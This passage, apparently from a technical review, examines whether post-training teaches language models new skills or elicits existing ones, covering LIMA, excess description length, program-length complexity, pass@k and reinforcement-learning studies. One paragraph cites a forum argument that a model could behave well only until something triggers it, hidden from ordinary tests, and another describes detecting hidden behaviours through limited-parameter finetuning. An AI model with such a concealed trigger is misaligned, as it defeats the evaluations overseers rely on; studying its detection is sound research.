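| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewrites | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Rewrites only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

Training taught the model new information, since the documents didn't exist when its earlier training data was collected. Rewrites helped most with both kinds of question, even though they contained the exact words of the answers less often than the originals did. Paraphrases, which changed only the wording, added almost nothing, whereas in the biographies, changes of wording and order had accounted for nearly all the improvement. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing helps mainly when batches are small, which may explain some of the difference between these results.

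The gains are modest, though, and the best model still got fewer than half of the factual questions right. The last column measures how likely the model was to complete a sentence from the document with the right words. If the figures are natural logarithms, the fourth version of the training made those words about 850 times as likely as before, but their typical probability was still only about 0.00007. So for many facts, training had strengthened an association without making it the model's first answer. Lee and colleagues cite a more successful experiment by other researchers, in which a 70-billion-weight model recalled 62.7% of the facts in new encyclopedia-style documents after training on elaborate rewrites.

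How well a model learns a new fact also depends on what it already knows. In the OLMo-2 experiments, the 1-billion-weight model gained little from rewrites, while the advantage appeared at 7 billion weights and grew with size. Lee and colleagues also tried adding contextual knowledge, which was material a document refers to, such as the papers or court opinions it cites, and prerequisite knowledge, which was the basic concepts needed to understand the document, written up as a textbook. They report that both help when the model has gaps in its background knowledge. A model with random starting weights would have almost no background knowledge, so it would presumably learn much less from the same 36 documents than a pretrained model, even though their contents would be equally new to both.

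## Measurements of how much information finetuning adds

PaLM 2-S fitted examples about facts it had already learned much faster than examples about new ones, so the amount of finetuning a model needs may indicate how much it had learned beforehand. Several research groups have measured that amount in examples, weights or bits. They argue that if finetuning adds very little information but takes a model from poor to strong performance on a task, most of what the task requires must already have been in the weights.

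Suppose the shortest program that labels grinder reviews with 93% accuracy is 50 million bits long, but only 5,000 bits if it can run the shop's pretrained model. The model then saves 49,995,000 bits, which is one measure of how much information its weights contain about the task.

The argument depends on both figures. A short program that counts words such as "broken" and "refund" might label 70% of the reviews correctly without any model. Raising the pretrained model to 70% with a little finetuning would therefore be almost no evidence of what the model knew.

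Even when these measurements show that finetuning added little information, that information may be new to the model. The sentence "Low retention is good: few grounds stay in the machine" takes up only 432 bits as plain text, but it could teach a model a meaning it had never come across.

### Few examples

Zhou and colleagues made the argument with LIMA's 1,000 examples, which came mainly from question-and-answer forums and the researchers. The prompts covered varied subjects, while the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. Finetuning on these examples was enough to make the base model follow instructions well.

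The number of training examples is a crude measure of information, because a page-long answer can carry thousands of bits and a positive-or-negative label at most one. If each of LIMA's responses carried 1,000 bits, they would carry a million bits in total, while the model's 65 billion weights take up about a trillion bits at 16 bits each. But the model's size doesn't show how much it knows, because the same network with random weights would take up just as much space.

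*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning. Finetuning on 1,000 examples made a model perform as well as o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and the paper concludes that the ability was most likely already in the pretrained weights. It adds that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that post-training can't teach a new one.

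Comparing models of different sizes strengthens the evidence from small datasets. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* compares three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, finetuned on worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-weight version recovered substantial reasoning performance with as few as 29 solutions. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out examples fell.

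Twenty-nine solutions can hardly teach a model to reason from nothing, and the smaller models' failure confirms that the solutions alone weren't enough. The largest model must already have had something the others lacked. This could be reasoning ability or a greater capacity to learn from few examples, which larger models also showed in the Python experiments. All three models had already been post-trained, so some of the ability may not have come from pretraining.

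### Few weights

Researchers can also limit how many numbers finetuning is free to change. Aghajanyan and colleagues did this with pretrained language models in 2020, using an older idea called intrinsic dimension. Training doesn't adjust each weight separately. It adjusts a short list of $d$ numbers, $z$, and a fixed random matrix $R$ spreads their effect over all the weights:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pretrained}} + Rz$$

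$R$ has a row for every weight and a column for each of the $d$ numbers in $z$. It contains no information about the task, so $z$ must hold everything finetuning adds. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ with which the model can reach a chosen score.

*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) cites this work as evidence that pretrained models can adapt by training very few parameters, and adds a small test. A tiny BERT was finetuned on SST-2 with its embeddings fixed and its other 413,314 weights adjusted through random matrices. As $d$ increased, training changed sharply from failing to working. In another test, an image network needed a larger $d$ to sort photographs into 100 classes than into 10, although the two versions had nearly the same number of weights. The required $d$ therefore depends on the task as well as the network.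 The paper warns against applying its result for one tiny model to large ones.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler restriction on larger models. It picks some of a model's weights at random, trains only those and freezes the rest. It then measures how much of the benefit of full finetuning remains:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_k - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

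Here $S_k$ is the score after training $k$ weights, and the other two are the scores before finetuning and after finetuning every weight. With 10 to 100 trained weights, the share was as high as 50%. Reaching 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of trained weights. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained weights and the share across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

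At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, and 10,000 can hold 20 kilobytes. A random number generator can choose which weights to train, so recording the choice adds almost no information. Even 20 kilobytes seems far too little to contain a general skill such as reading English or doing arithmetic.

But the gap between the base score and the full score may not reflect a gain in skill. Suppose a base model gets 10% on a set of arithmetic problems because it keeps writing after the answer, and full finetuning raises this to 50%. If learning to stop after the answer is worth 20 points, finetuning a handful of weights could recover half the gap by teaching the model only to stop. This would show that the model could do some arithmetic before finetuning, but it would not show where the other 20 points came from.

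Some behaviours may also be so simple that any model could learn them when only a few weights are trained. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) therefore adds control models of similar size that its researchers believe lack the behaviour. They train a random fraction of the weights for 100 steps and compare the resulting score with the score after training all the weights. If a model has a hidden behaviour, they expect it to recover more of that behaviour than the controls do. Comparing models with controls is a better test than a low count of weights alone, because it accounts for how easy the behaviour is to learn.

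### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure information in bits by treating training as a way to send a message. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same training program. Both have the inputs, such as the shop's reviews, but only Alice has the labels. She uses the model's prediction to encode the first label and sends it to Bob. A label to which the model gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a label with probability one half takes 1 bit, and one with probability one sixteenth takes 4 bits. Bob decodes the label, both train their copies on that example, and Alice encodes the next label with the updated model.

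By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. Some of her message would have been necessary even with the trained model, because it still can't predict labels perfectly. Donoway and colleagues subtract that part and call the remainder excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on held-out examples.

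Suppose two models each train on ten examples and finish with a test loss of 0.5 bits. The first model's losses are 4, 1 and then 0.5 eight times, which add up to 9 bits. Its excess description length is $9 - 10 \times 0.5 = 4$ bits. The second model's losses fall evenly from 4 to 0.85 and add up to 24.25 bits, so its excess description length is 19.25 bits. A comparison of scores before and after finetuning would not distinguish the two models, because both started with a loss of 4 bits and ended with 0.5.

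The measure also changes differently with the number of examples in the two runs. The table shows what the measure would have been if training had stopped earlier, assuming that the test loss at each point equals the loss on the next example.

| Examples | First model, total bits | First model, bits per example | Second model, total bits | Second model, bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
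| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 5.25 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 19.25 | 1.93 |

Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to look like the first model. The first examples identify the task, and later ones have less and less to add, so the bits per example fall from the start. In teaching, the bits per example can rise for a while, because some tasks have many parts and a model can't generalise until it has met most of them. If grinder reviews contained ten equally common kinds of complaint, one per review, the shop would need about 29 reviews on average before every kind had appeared:

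$$10 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10}\right) \approx 29$$

The format of the answers can hide this pattern. A model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", so the bits per example may drop at first even when it still has to learn how to find the answer. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

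### Why a low value is ambiguous

If the shop assigned its labels by tossing a coin, the model's loss on each label would be 1 bit before training, and the trained model's loss on each new label would still be 1 bit. Ten examples would give an excess description length of $10 - 10 \times 1 = 0$. The model might memorise all ten labels after enough passes through the data, but memorising them would not by itself change the result, because the sum uses the loss on each example before the model first trains on it, and the subtracted term uses the loss on new examples. If memorising made the model overconfident and raised its test loss to 1.2 bits per label, the result would be $10 - 10 \times 1.2 = -2$.

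A value of zero is reasonable here because there was nothing general to learn. But a model that already labelled reviews perfectly before finetuning would also have a value of zero. A low value therefore suggests elicitation only if the score rose substantially during finetuning. The transfer gap for the cat genome was ambiguous in the same way.

The measure is also low when finetuning teaches something that applies to few inputs. If a rule applies to a share $\pi$ of the inputs and saves $\Delta$ bits each time, learning it lowers the average loss by only $\pi\Delta$. Suppose 1% of reviews mention retention, and learning how they use the word saves 1 bit on each of those. The average test loss would fall by only 0.01 bits, even if the model had never seen the word used that way before.

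The result also depends on the training procedure. If the learning rate is too low, the losses fall slowly and elicitation can look more like teaching. Comparisons therefore need to use the same procedure or vary it deliberately. Donoway and colleagues also stress that they measure improvement in prediction, which could come from understanding, pattern matching or memorisation.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several model families, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. It reports that elicitation requires orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to produce much of the performance the model could achieve.

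Such results can be circular. If researchers call a task elicitation because it took few bits, they can't then use it as evidence that elicitation takes few bits. They need to know separately whether the model already had the ability. In a controlled experiment that Donoway and colleagues summarise from a companion paper, researchers solved this problem by first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then measuring the model on a target task that had previously shown the pattern of teaching. The task now showed the pattern of elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the excess description length dropped to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

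This is the best evidence that the measure tracks prior ability, because only the preparation changed. It is less clear how well the measure works when a model has only some of the skills a task requires. The skills it already has might appear within a few examples, while the others might take thousands.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count bits, but they measure the length of a complete program rather than the information in the labels. Let $T$ be a task and $\delta$ a target score. The complexity of the task at that score is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches it:

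$$C(T_\delta) = \min\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P) \ge \delta\}$$

If the program can also use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The difference between $C(T_\delta)$ and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the information the model holds about the task, which was 49,995,000 bits in the opening example. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest have a high $C(T_\delta)$ but a low $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ when $\theta$ comes from pretraining.

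No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so the researchers looked for short programs that work. The length of each one is an upper bound on the length of the shortest. Their programs contain a prompt, an adapter, or training examples for finetuning the model each time the program runs.

The researchers compress prompts and examples with the model itself, so text that the model predicts well takes up few bits. The program's length excludes the model and the standard Python libraries. It also excludes the search for the program, so a short program may have taken a lot of computation to find. For example, an adapter counts only for its own weights, even if it took 395,000 examples to train.

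| Model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million | 67.6% (its best) |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million | 68.5% (its best) |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | about 50 billion | 58.4% (its best) |

Before adaptation, none of the pretrained models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU on translation. The 4,358-bit program is 545 bytes long, and most of it is code. If it uses a compressed prompt, the script that loads the prompt takes up 3,704 bits, which leaves 654 bits of information about mathematics. If it trains on examples, the script takes up 2,832 bits, which leaves 1,526. The program can't use an adapter, because the script for that takes up 8,376 bits.

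The 654-bit program was probably a prompt, because prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs. If so, Olmo3-32B solved most of the problems without any change to its weights. A prompt of that length can show what kind of answer the researchers want, but it is too short to teach a model English and arithmetic. This is strong evidence that the model already had most of the skill and scored low before adaptation because of how the researchers had posed the problems.

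The result for SmolLM3 seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its score levelled off only at about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. The model's 3 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up about the same space ($4.8 \times 10^{10}$ bits), so the program seems to contain a complete set of finetuned weights.

This bound is almost certainly far too high. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the size of the GSM8K training data at $3 \times 10^7$ bits. A program containing all of this data could repeat the finetuning run and arrive at the same weights, and its length would be less than a thousandth of the bound. They tested programs with the full dataset, but not at the lowest learning rate they used when storing all the weights, which may be why none of those programs did as well. They make a similar argument about a method that compresses finetuning's changes to about one bit per weight.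 For SmolLM3 this would still be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the training data, so counting changed weights can greatly overstate how much a model learned.

The other half of the argument, that the task is complex without a model, has not been measured. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that $C(T_\delta)$ is too difficult to estimate. A program could contain a whole model, so the weights of a post-trained SmolLM3 that scores 82.8% on GSM8K give an upper bound on $C(T_\delta)$ of about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, but a much shorter program might reach the same score. Olmo3 failed when trained from random weights, which suggests, though only indirectly, that GSM8K is hard to learn from its own training data.

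Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the search with post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. With these models, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits hardly changed the score, whereas the pretrained Olmo3-7B had reached its best score only with programs millions of bits long. They conclude that post-training makes abilities from pretraining far easier to access.

However, the developers of both models had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, so the post-trained models had in effect already received much of the information in the longer programs. The researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain the result, and they ran further tests on translation and another language task to separate the two effects.

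### Do scores level off?

The superficial alignment hypothesis seems to predict that a model will soon reach its best score during finetuning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this with base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. They finetuned them on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as

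$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted for each model and task. If $b$ were 4, for instance, 1,000 examples would give only 56% of the accuracy that 10,000 give. The curve can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100%, and none of the training sets had more than 15,000 examples.

They also questioned how LIMA had measured success. They finetuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a single task each. On GSM8K, the LIMA copy got 14.7% of the answers right and the copy trained on mathematics got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. A preference test can evidently reward the style of an assistant even when the answers are wrong. Style may also explain part of the difference in accuracy,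 since the LIMA copy wasn't trained on GSM8K's answer format.

To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and with the full training set. They infer that the models either improved their reasoning or learned to apply it effectively. The second possibility is a form of elicitation, and the error counts are consistent with both. Olmo3-32B's success with a very short program shows that a model can make far fewer mistakes in mathematics without learning any new mathematics.

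Another of their experiments, meant to prepare for a test of new knowledge, also points towards elicitation. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and this rose to 32% after finetuning on multi-step questions that contained nothing about those events. The extra correct answers must have come from better guessing or from information about the events that was already in the weights.

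Nathan Lambert also calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in Interconnects. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and improve its results on tests of conversation, but that these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He points to the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct 2, where models kept improving with more data, up to 14.3 million examples. His own group raised the average score of its OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by changing the post-training and leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

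Lambert still describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviours from the base model, rather than mainly teaching new skills. He notes that most of the gain from the mathematics dataset came early. He disagrees largely with the word "superficial". Bringing out an ability the base model already has can take a great deal of work and change the model's behaviour considerably.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that claims about how much information adaptation takes must specify a target score. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with 4,358 bits, and using about 275 times as many bits added only 6.2 points. The first result fits the hypothesis, while the further gain fits the objection. Adaptation takes very little information if the target is 70%, but it may take a great deal to reach 95%, a score none of their programs came close to.

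*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post about LIMA, had also pointed out this gap in the hypothesis. LIMA says that a small set of examples can "sufficiently" tune a model but doesn't define "sufficiently", and the post asks whether responding safely 80% of the time would count. The post also argues that a small set of good answers is consistent with a character that behaves well only until something triggers it. Ordinary test prompts wouldn't reveal such a character, however high the required score.

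Specifying a target score resolves the apparent contradiction but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose that score or the maximum program length that would still count as superficial, so they report the whole curve. Supporters can cite its steep beginning, and critics can cite its long tail. The curve is more informative than a verdict on the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether the bits in the tail bring out skills the model already had or add new ones.

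The definition of "superficial" matters too. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* counts knowledge as superficial only if a model gains it from a retrained final layer, and finds that this isn't enough for GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a model can hold knowledge that a linear layer can't extract, just as a linear probe can miss information in ELMo. In their tests, retraining the final layer gave neither short programs nor high scores, so it was a poor way to measure how little information the model needed.

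The case for the hypothesis is strongest for conversation, which it originally addressed. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gave base models a few examples and rough hints about the content of the response. Their responses then resembled those of post-trained models as closely as the post-trained models' responses resembled one another. The hints supplied some of the content, so the base models weren't relying only on their own knowledge. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) agrees that much of what changes after pretraining is a narrow set of stylistic words, but suggests that reasoning abilities may be less superficial.

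SmolLM3's results give some support to that suggestion. Post-training raised its best score on GSM8K from 58.4%, the highest any tested program achieved with the pretrained version, to 82.8%. The developers used 37.5 billion tokens for post-training, vastly more information than any prompt could hold. If the pretrained version came from the end of the first training stage, as in most of the experiments, the model also trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between that stage and post-training. With so much more data, the 24-point gain could easily include new skills as well as better access to old ones.

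## Evidence from reinforcement learning and longer training after pretraining

SmolLM3's 24-point gain on GSM8K came after far more training than most finetuning experiments use. Training on 1,000 examples may mainly teach a model to use what it already knows, but this explanation is less plausible when developers spend a large part of their computing budget after pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits formulas to training runs to estimate the best division of a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. The exact shares are uncertain because scores change little near the best split. They are also estimates of what would work best for small models, and laboratories may spend more or less. Still,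 reinforcement learning could teach a model a great deal if it uses a quarter of the budget.

### How a model learns from checkable answers

Much of this later training is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. Suppose the grinder shop wants its model to answer questions such as "A grinder produces 2.5 grams of coffee a second. How long does it need for 18 grams?" For each question, training goes through four steps:

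1. The model writes several solutions, say eight, with some randomness.
2. A checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right (7.2 seconds) and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, scores solution $i$ by its advantage,

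$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards from that question don't change the weights. The algorithm adds a tiny number to $\sigma_r$ to avoid dividing by zero.

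A network with random weights would be in this position on nearly every question. If it chose evenly among 50,000 tokens and the checker needed only the three tokens "7", "." and "2", it would succeed about once in 125 trillion tries. Comparing pretrained and random starts is therefore pointless here, because the random start would almost never receive a reward. Reinforcement learning can work from random weights in other settings, though. AlphaZero learned Go from scratch, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues note in a post about their work. A game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, so AlphaZero had wins to learn from at the start.

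If reinforcement learning improves a language model, the model must have produced some right answers during training. Those answers are a direct sign of prior ability, but only on the questions it answered correctly. A model may learn from questions it sometimes gets right and then correctly answer others that it always got wrong before.

### Counting successes over many samples

Researchers test whether a model could already solve a problem before reinforcement learning by sampling many answers from it. They report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$.

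In an invented example, a base model solves problem A on 10% of tries and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of tries and never solves B.

| Samples per problem | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, pass@k | After training, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model can solve more problems if it has enough tries.

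Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion against versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and another set of mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with one sample per problem, but on all six mathematics benchmarks the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of samples, $k$, rose to the tens or hundreds. On one of them, Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. The pattern also held in programming and visual reasoning.

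During one training run, accuracy on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 steadily fell. Yue and colleagues also compared the models on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and found that the trained model solved almost none that the base model couldn't. For two of these problems, they measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. These solutions resembled ones the base model already tended to write.

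Training makes a model's answers less varied, which could explain why it gains less from extra tries. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling to match the base model's, the trained model still fell behind at large $k$, so lost variety explains only part of the result. With all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, the trained model's score on one try stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

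These results fit the idea that training mainly teaches a model to use its abilities more reliably. But Yue and colleagues found a different pattern for distillation, which is finetuning on solutions written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every $k$, so finetuning in general is not limited to what the base model can produce.

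The result may not hold for all reinforcement learning either. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during pretraining. It worked even on very early checkpoints, and it widened the range of problems the model could solve. The range narrowed only when they finetuned the model on example solutions first. Such finetuning doesn't easily explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who also studied reinforcement learning applied directly to base models. Perhaps the pretraining data for those base models included many worked solutions, which would have had a similar effect to finetuning on examples. Bansal and colleagues also found that on harder problems, the choice of pretraining data mattered more to the success of reinforcement learning than model size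 did.

### Choosing among known strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a model knew before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic on 11 numbers with scrambled names, so the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic alone. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result instead and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards, which suits the second.

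Researchers finetuned three copies of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, one on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture. All three got about 80% of short problems right. The forward copy, for example, was nearly perfect on problems suited to forward solving and got 60 to 65% on those suited to backward solving. The mixed copy chose its strategy at random, so it used the wrong one half the time.

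Reinforcement learning on longer problems then quickly raised the mixed copy to at least 95%, mostly by teaching it which strategy to use for which problem. The forward copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward copy at about 50%. Neither discovered the missing strategy, although using it would have earned far more reward. The copies did get better at carrying out the strategies they had, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy improvement.

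### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning teaches models new skills by combining old ones. They first taught a model to predict what individual functions do to a string of letters. Reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function after another then taught it to solve combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two functions. The skill transferred to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's individual operations. The model didn't learn to combine functions from reinforcement learning on single functions, or from ordinary next-token training on the same combined problems.

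They also object to the evidence from pass@k, saying in their post that the base model catches up only on tasks where it already does well at large $k$. If it can eventually solve nearly every problem in the test, no amount of training can show a gain there.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested when models can combine two operations. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 58214 gives 82145 and then 12145. Qu finetuned three small models on different examples and measured pass@64 on 150 problems that mixed the two operations. Qu then trained each model with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded a solution only if every step was right. Each cell shows pass@64 before reinforcement learning, followed by single-try accuracy after it.

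| Finetuned on | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed problems | 3.3% / 17.2% | 2.0% / 23.4% | 9.3% / 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% / 0% | 0% / 47.6% | 0% / 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed problems | 18.0% / 45.2% | 63.3% / 97.9% | 7.3% / 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed problems | 89.3% / 98.8% | 98.7% / 98.9% | 53.3% / 86.8% |

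In the third row, all three models could perform each operation almost perfectly but never solved a mixed problem in 64 tries. Reinforcement learning helped only Gemma. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start improving.

Reinforcement learning raised the score of every model that had solved at least one test problem beforehand, and it often raised pass@64 as well. For Qwen3 in the fourth row, pass@64 rose from 18.0% to 48.2%, the opposite of the narrowing in the mathematics models. This is plausibly because the mathematics models could already solve most of their problems with enough tries, while Qwen3 had much more room to improve.

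*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck on problems that apply four string functions in a row, where accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Finetuning on combined examples first brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens in total. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that learned the separate skills first and were then trained with reinforcement learning on combined problems scored 36.93% on a test of generalisation. Models finetuned directly on combined examples, without reinforcement learning, scored 10.46%.

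The benefit extends beyond artificial strings. *Composition-RL* (2026) links existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. After training on chains of two, a 4-billion-weight model scored 69.39% on chains of three, compared with 40.27% after reinforcement learning on the original single problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, and that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

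*OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning on them, but failed in almost all cases when a problem needed two skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion weights learned to write programs that simulate moving objects, and that its success rate jumped suddenly after about 200 training steps. The model could combine these programs, but its success rate also stayed near zero on kinds of motion that required a new idea.

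Much of the disagreement is about which changes count as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw models learn to chain more steps together, but they consider this an improvement to an old strategy, while Yuan and colleagues would call it a new skill. None of these experiments shows a model inventing a strategy unlike anything it knew. But most used small models and short training, so they are weak evidence about the much longer training runs used for the largest systems.

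### Longer training and outside help

Longer training could give rare successes more time to accumulate. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves, and Liu and colleagues make the same case in *ProRL* (2025). But training longer is probably not enough by itself, since pass@256 fell as training continued in the experiment by Yue and colleagues.

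In their own method, Cai and colleagues sample 256 answers per problem to find the problems a model can't solve. They then finetune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it rarely solves and ten just beyond its reach, before applying ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than for the five starting models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

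Sixty worked solutions can't cover much mathematics, so the source of this gain is unclear. The teacher may have supplied strategies the model lacked, which reinforcement learning then made reliable. Or the solutions may have brought out strategies the model already had but used so rarely that none appeared in 256 samples.

In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) had the model being finetuned rewrite a stronger model's solutions in its own words. Their method repeatedly cuts the draft off at a random point and has the model write a new ending with the stronger model's solution in its context. It tends to keep the version that the model would have been more likely to write without that solution. The final text keeps the solution's information but is much more like the model's own writing.

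Training on rewritten versions of GPT-5's expert solutions raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on chemistry questions from 34.3% to 66.0%. Ordinary finetuning on GPT-5's original solutions raised it to 61.8%, but lowered the model's average on five older tests from 59.7% to 52.0%. With the rewritten solutions, that average fell only to 58.6%. In mathematics, ordinary finetuning on expert solutions reduced a 3-billion-weight model's score from 31.5% to 24.3%, while training on rewritten solutions raised it to 49.5%.

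The mathematics result looks at least partly like elicitation, because reinforcement learning without any expert solutions achieved nearly the same result (45.7%). The chemistry result looks more like teaching. In a version of the experiment with Olmo 3, the finetuned model stayed above the base model up to very large $k$. It solved some problems that the base model never solved, succeeding on up to 67.2% of tries. GPT-5's solutions could have supplied the missing chemistry. But a few of these problems may have needed only a small correction, because some questions are multiple-choice, and a model that picks the same wrong option every time will fail at any $k$.

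### One right answer in a thousand

Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new often depends on whether very rare successes count as existing ability. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries is unreliable, but it may already have most of what the problem requires. A network with random starting weights would almost never write even one sensible line of working.

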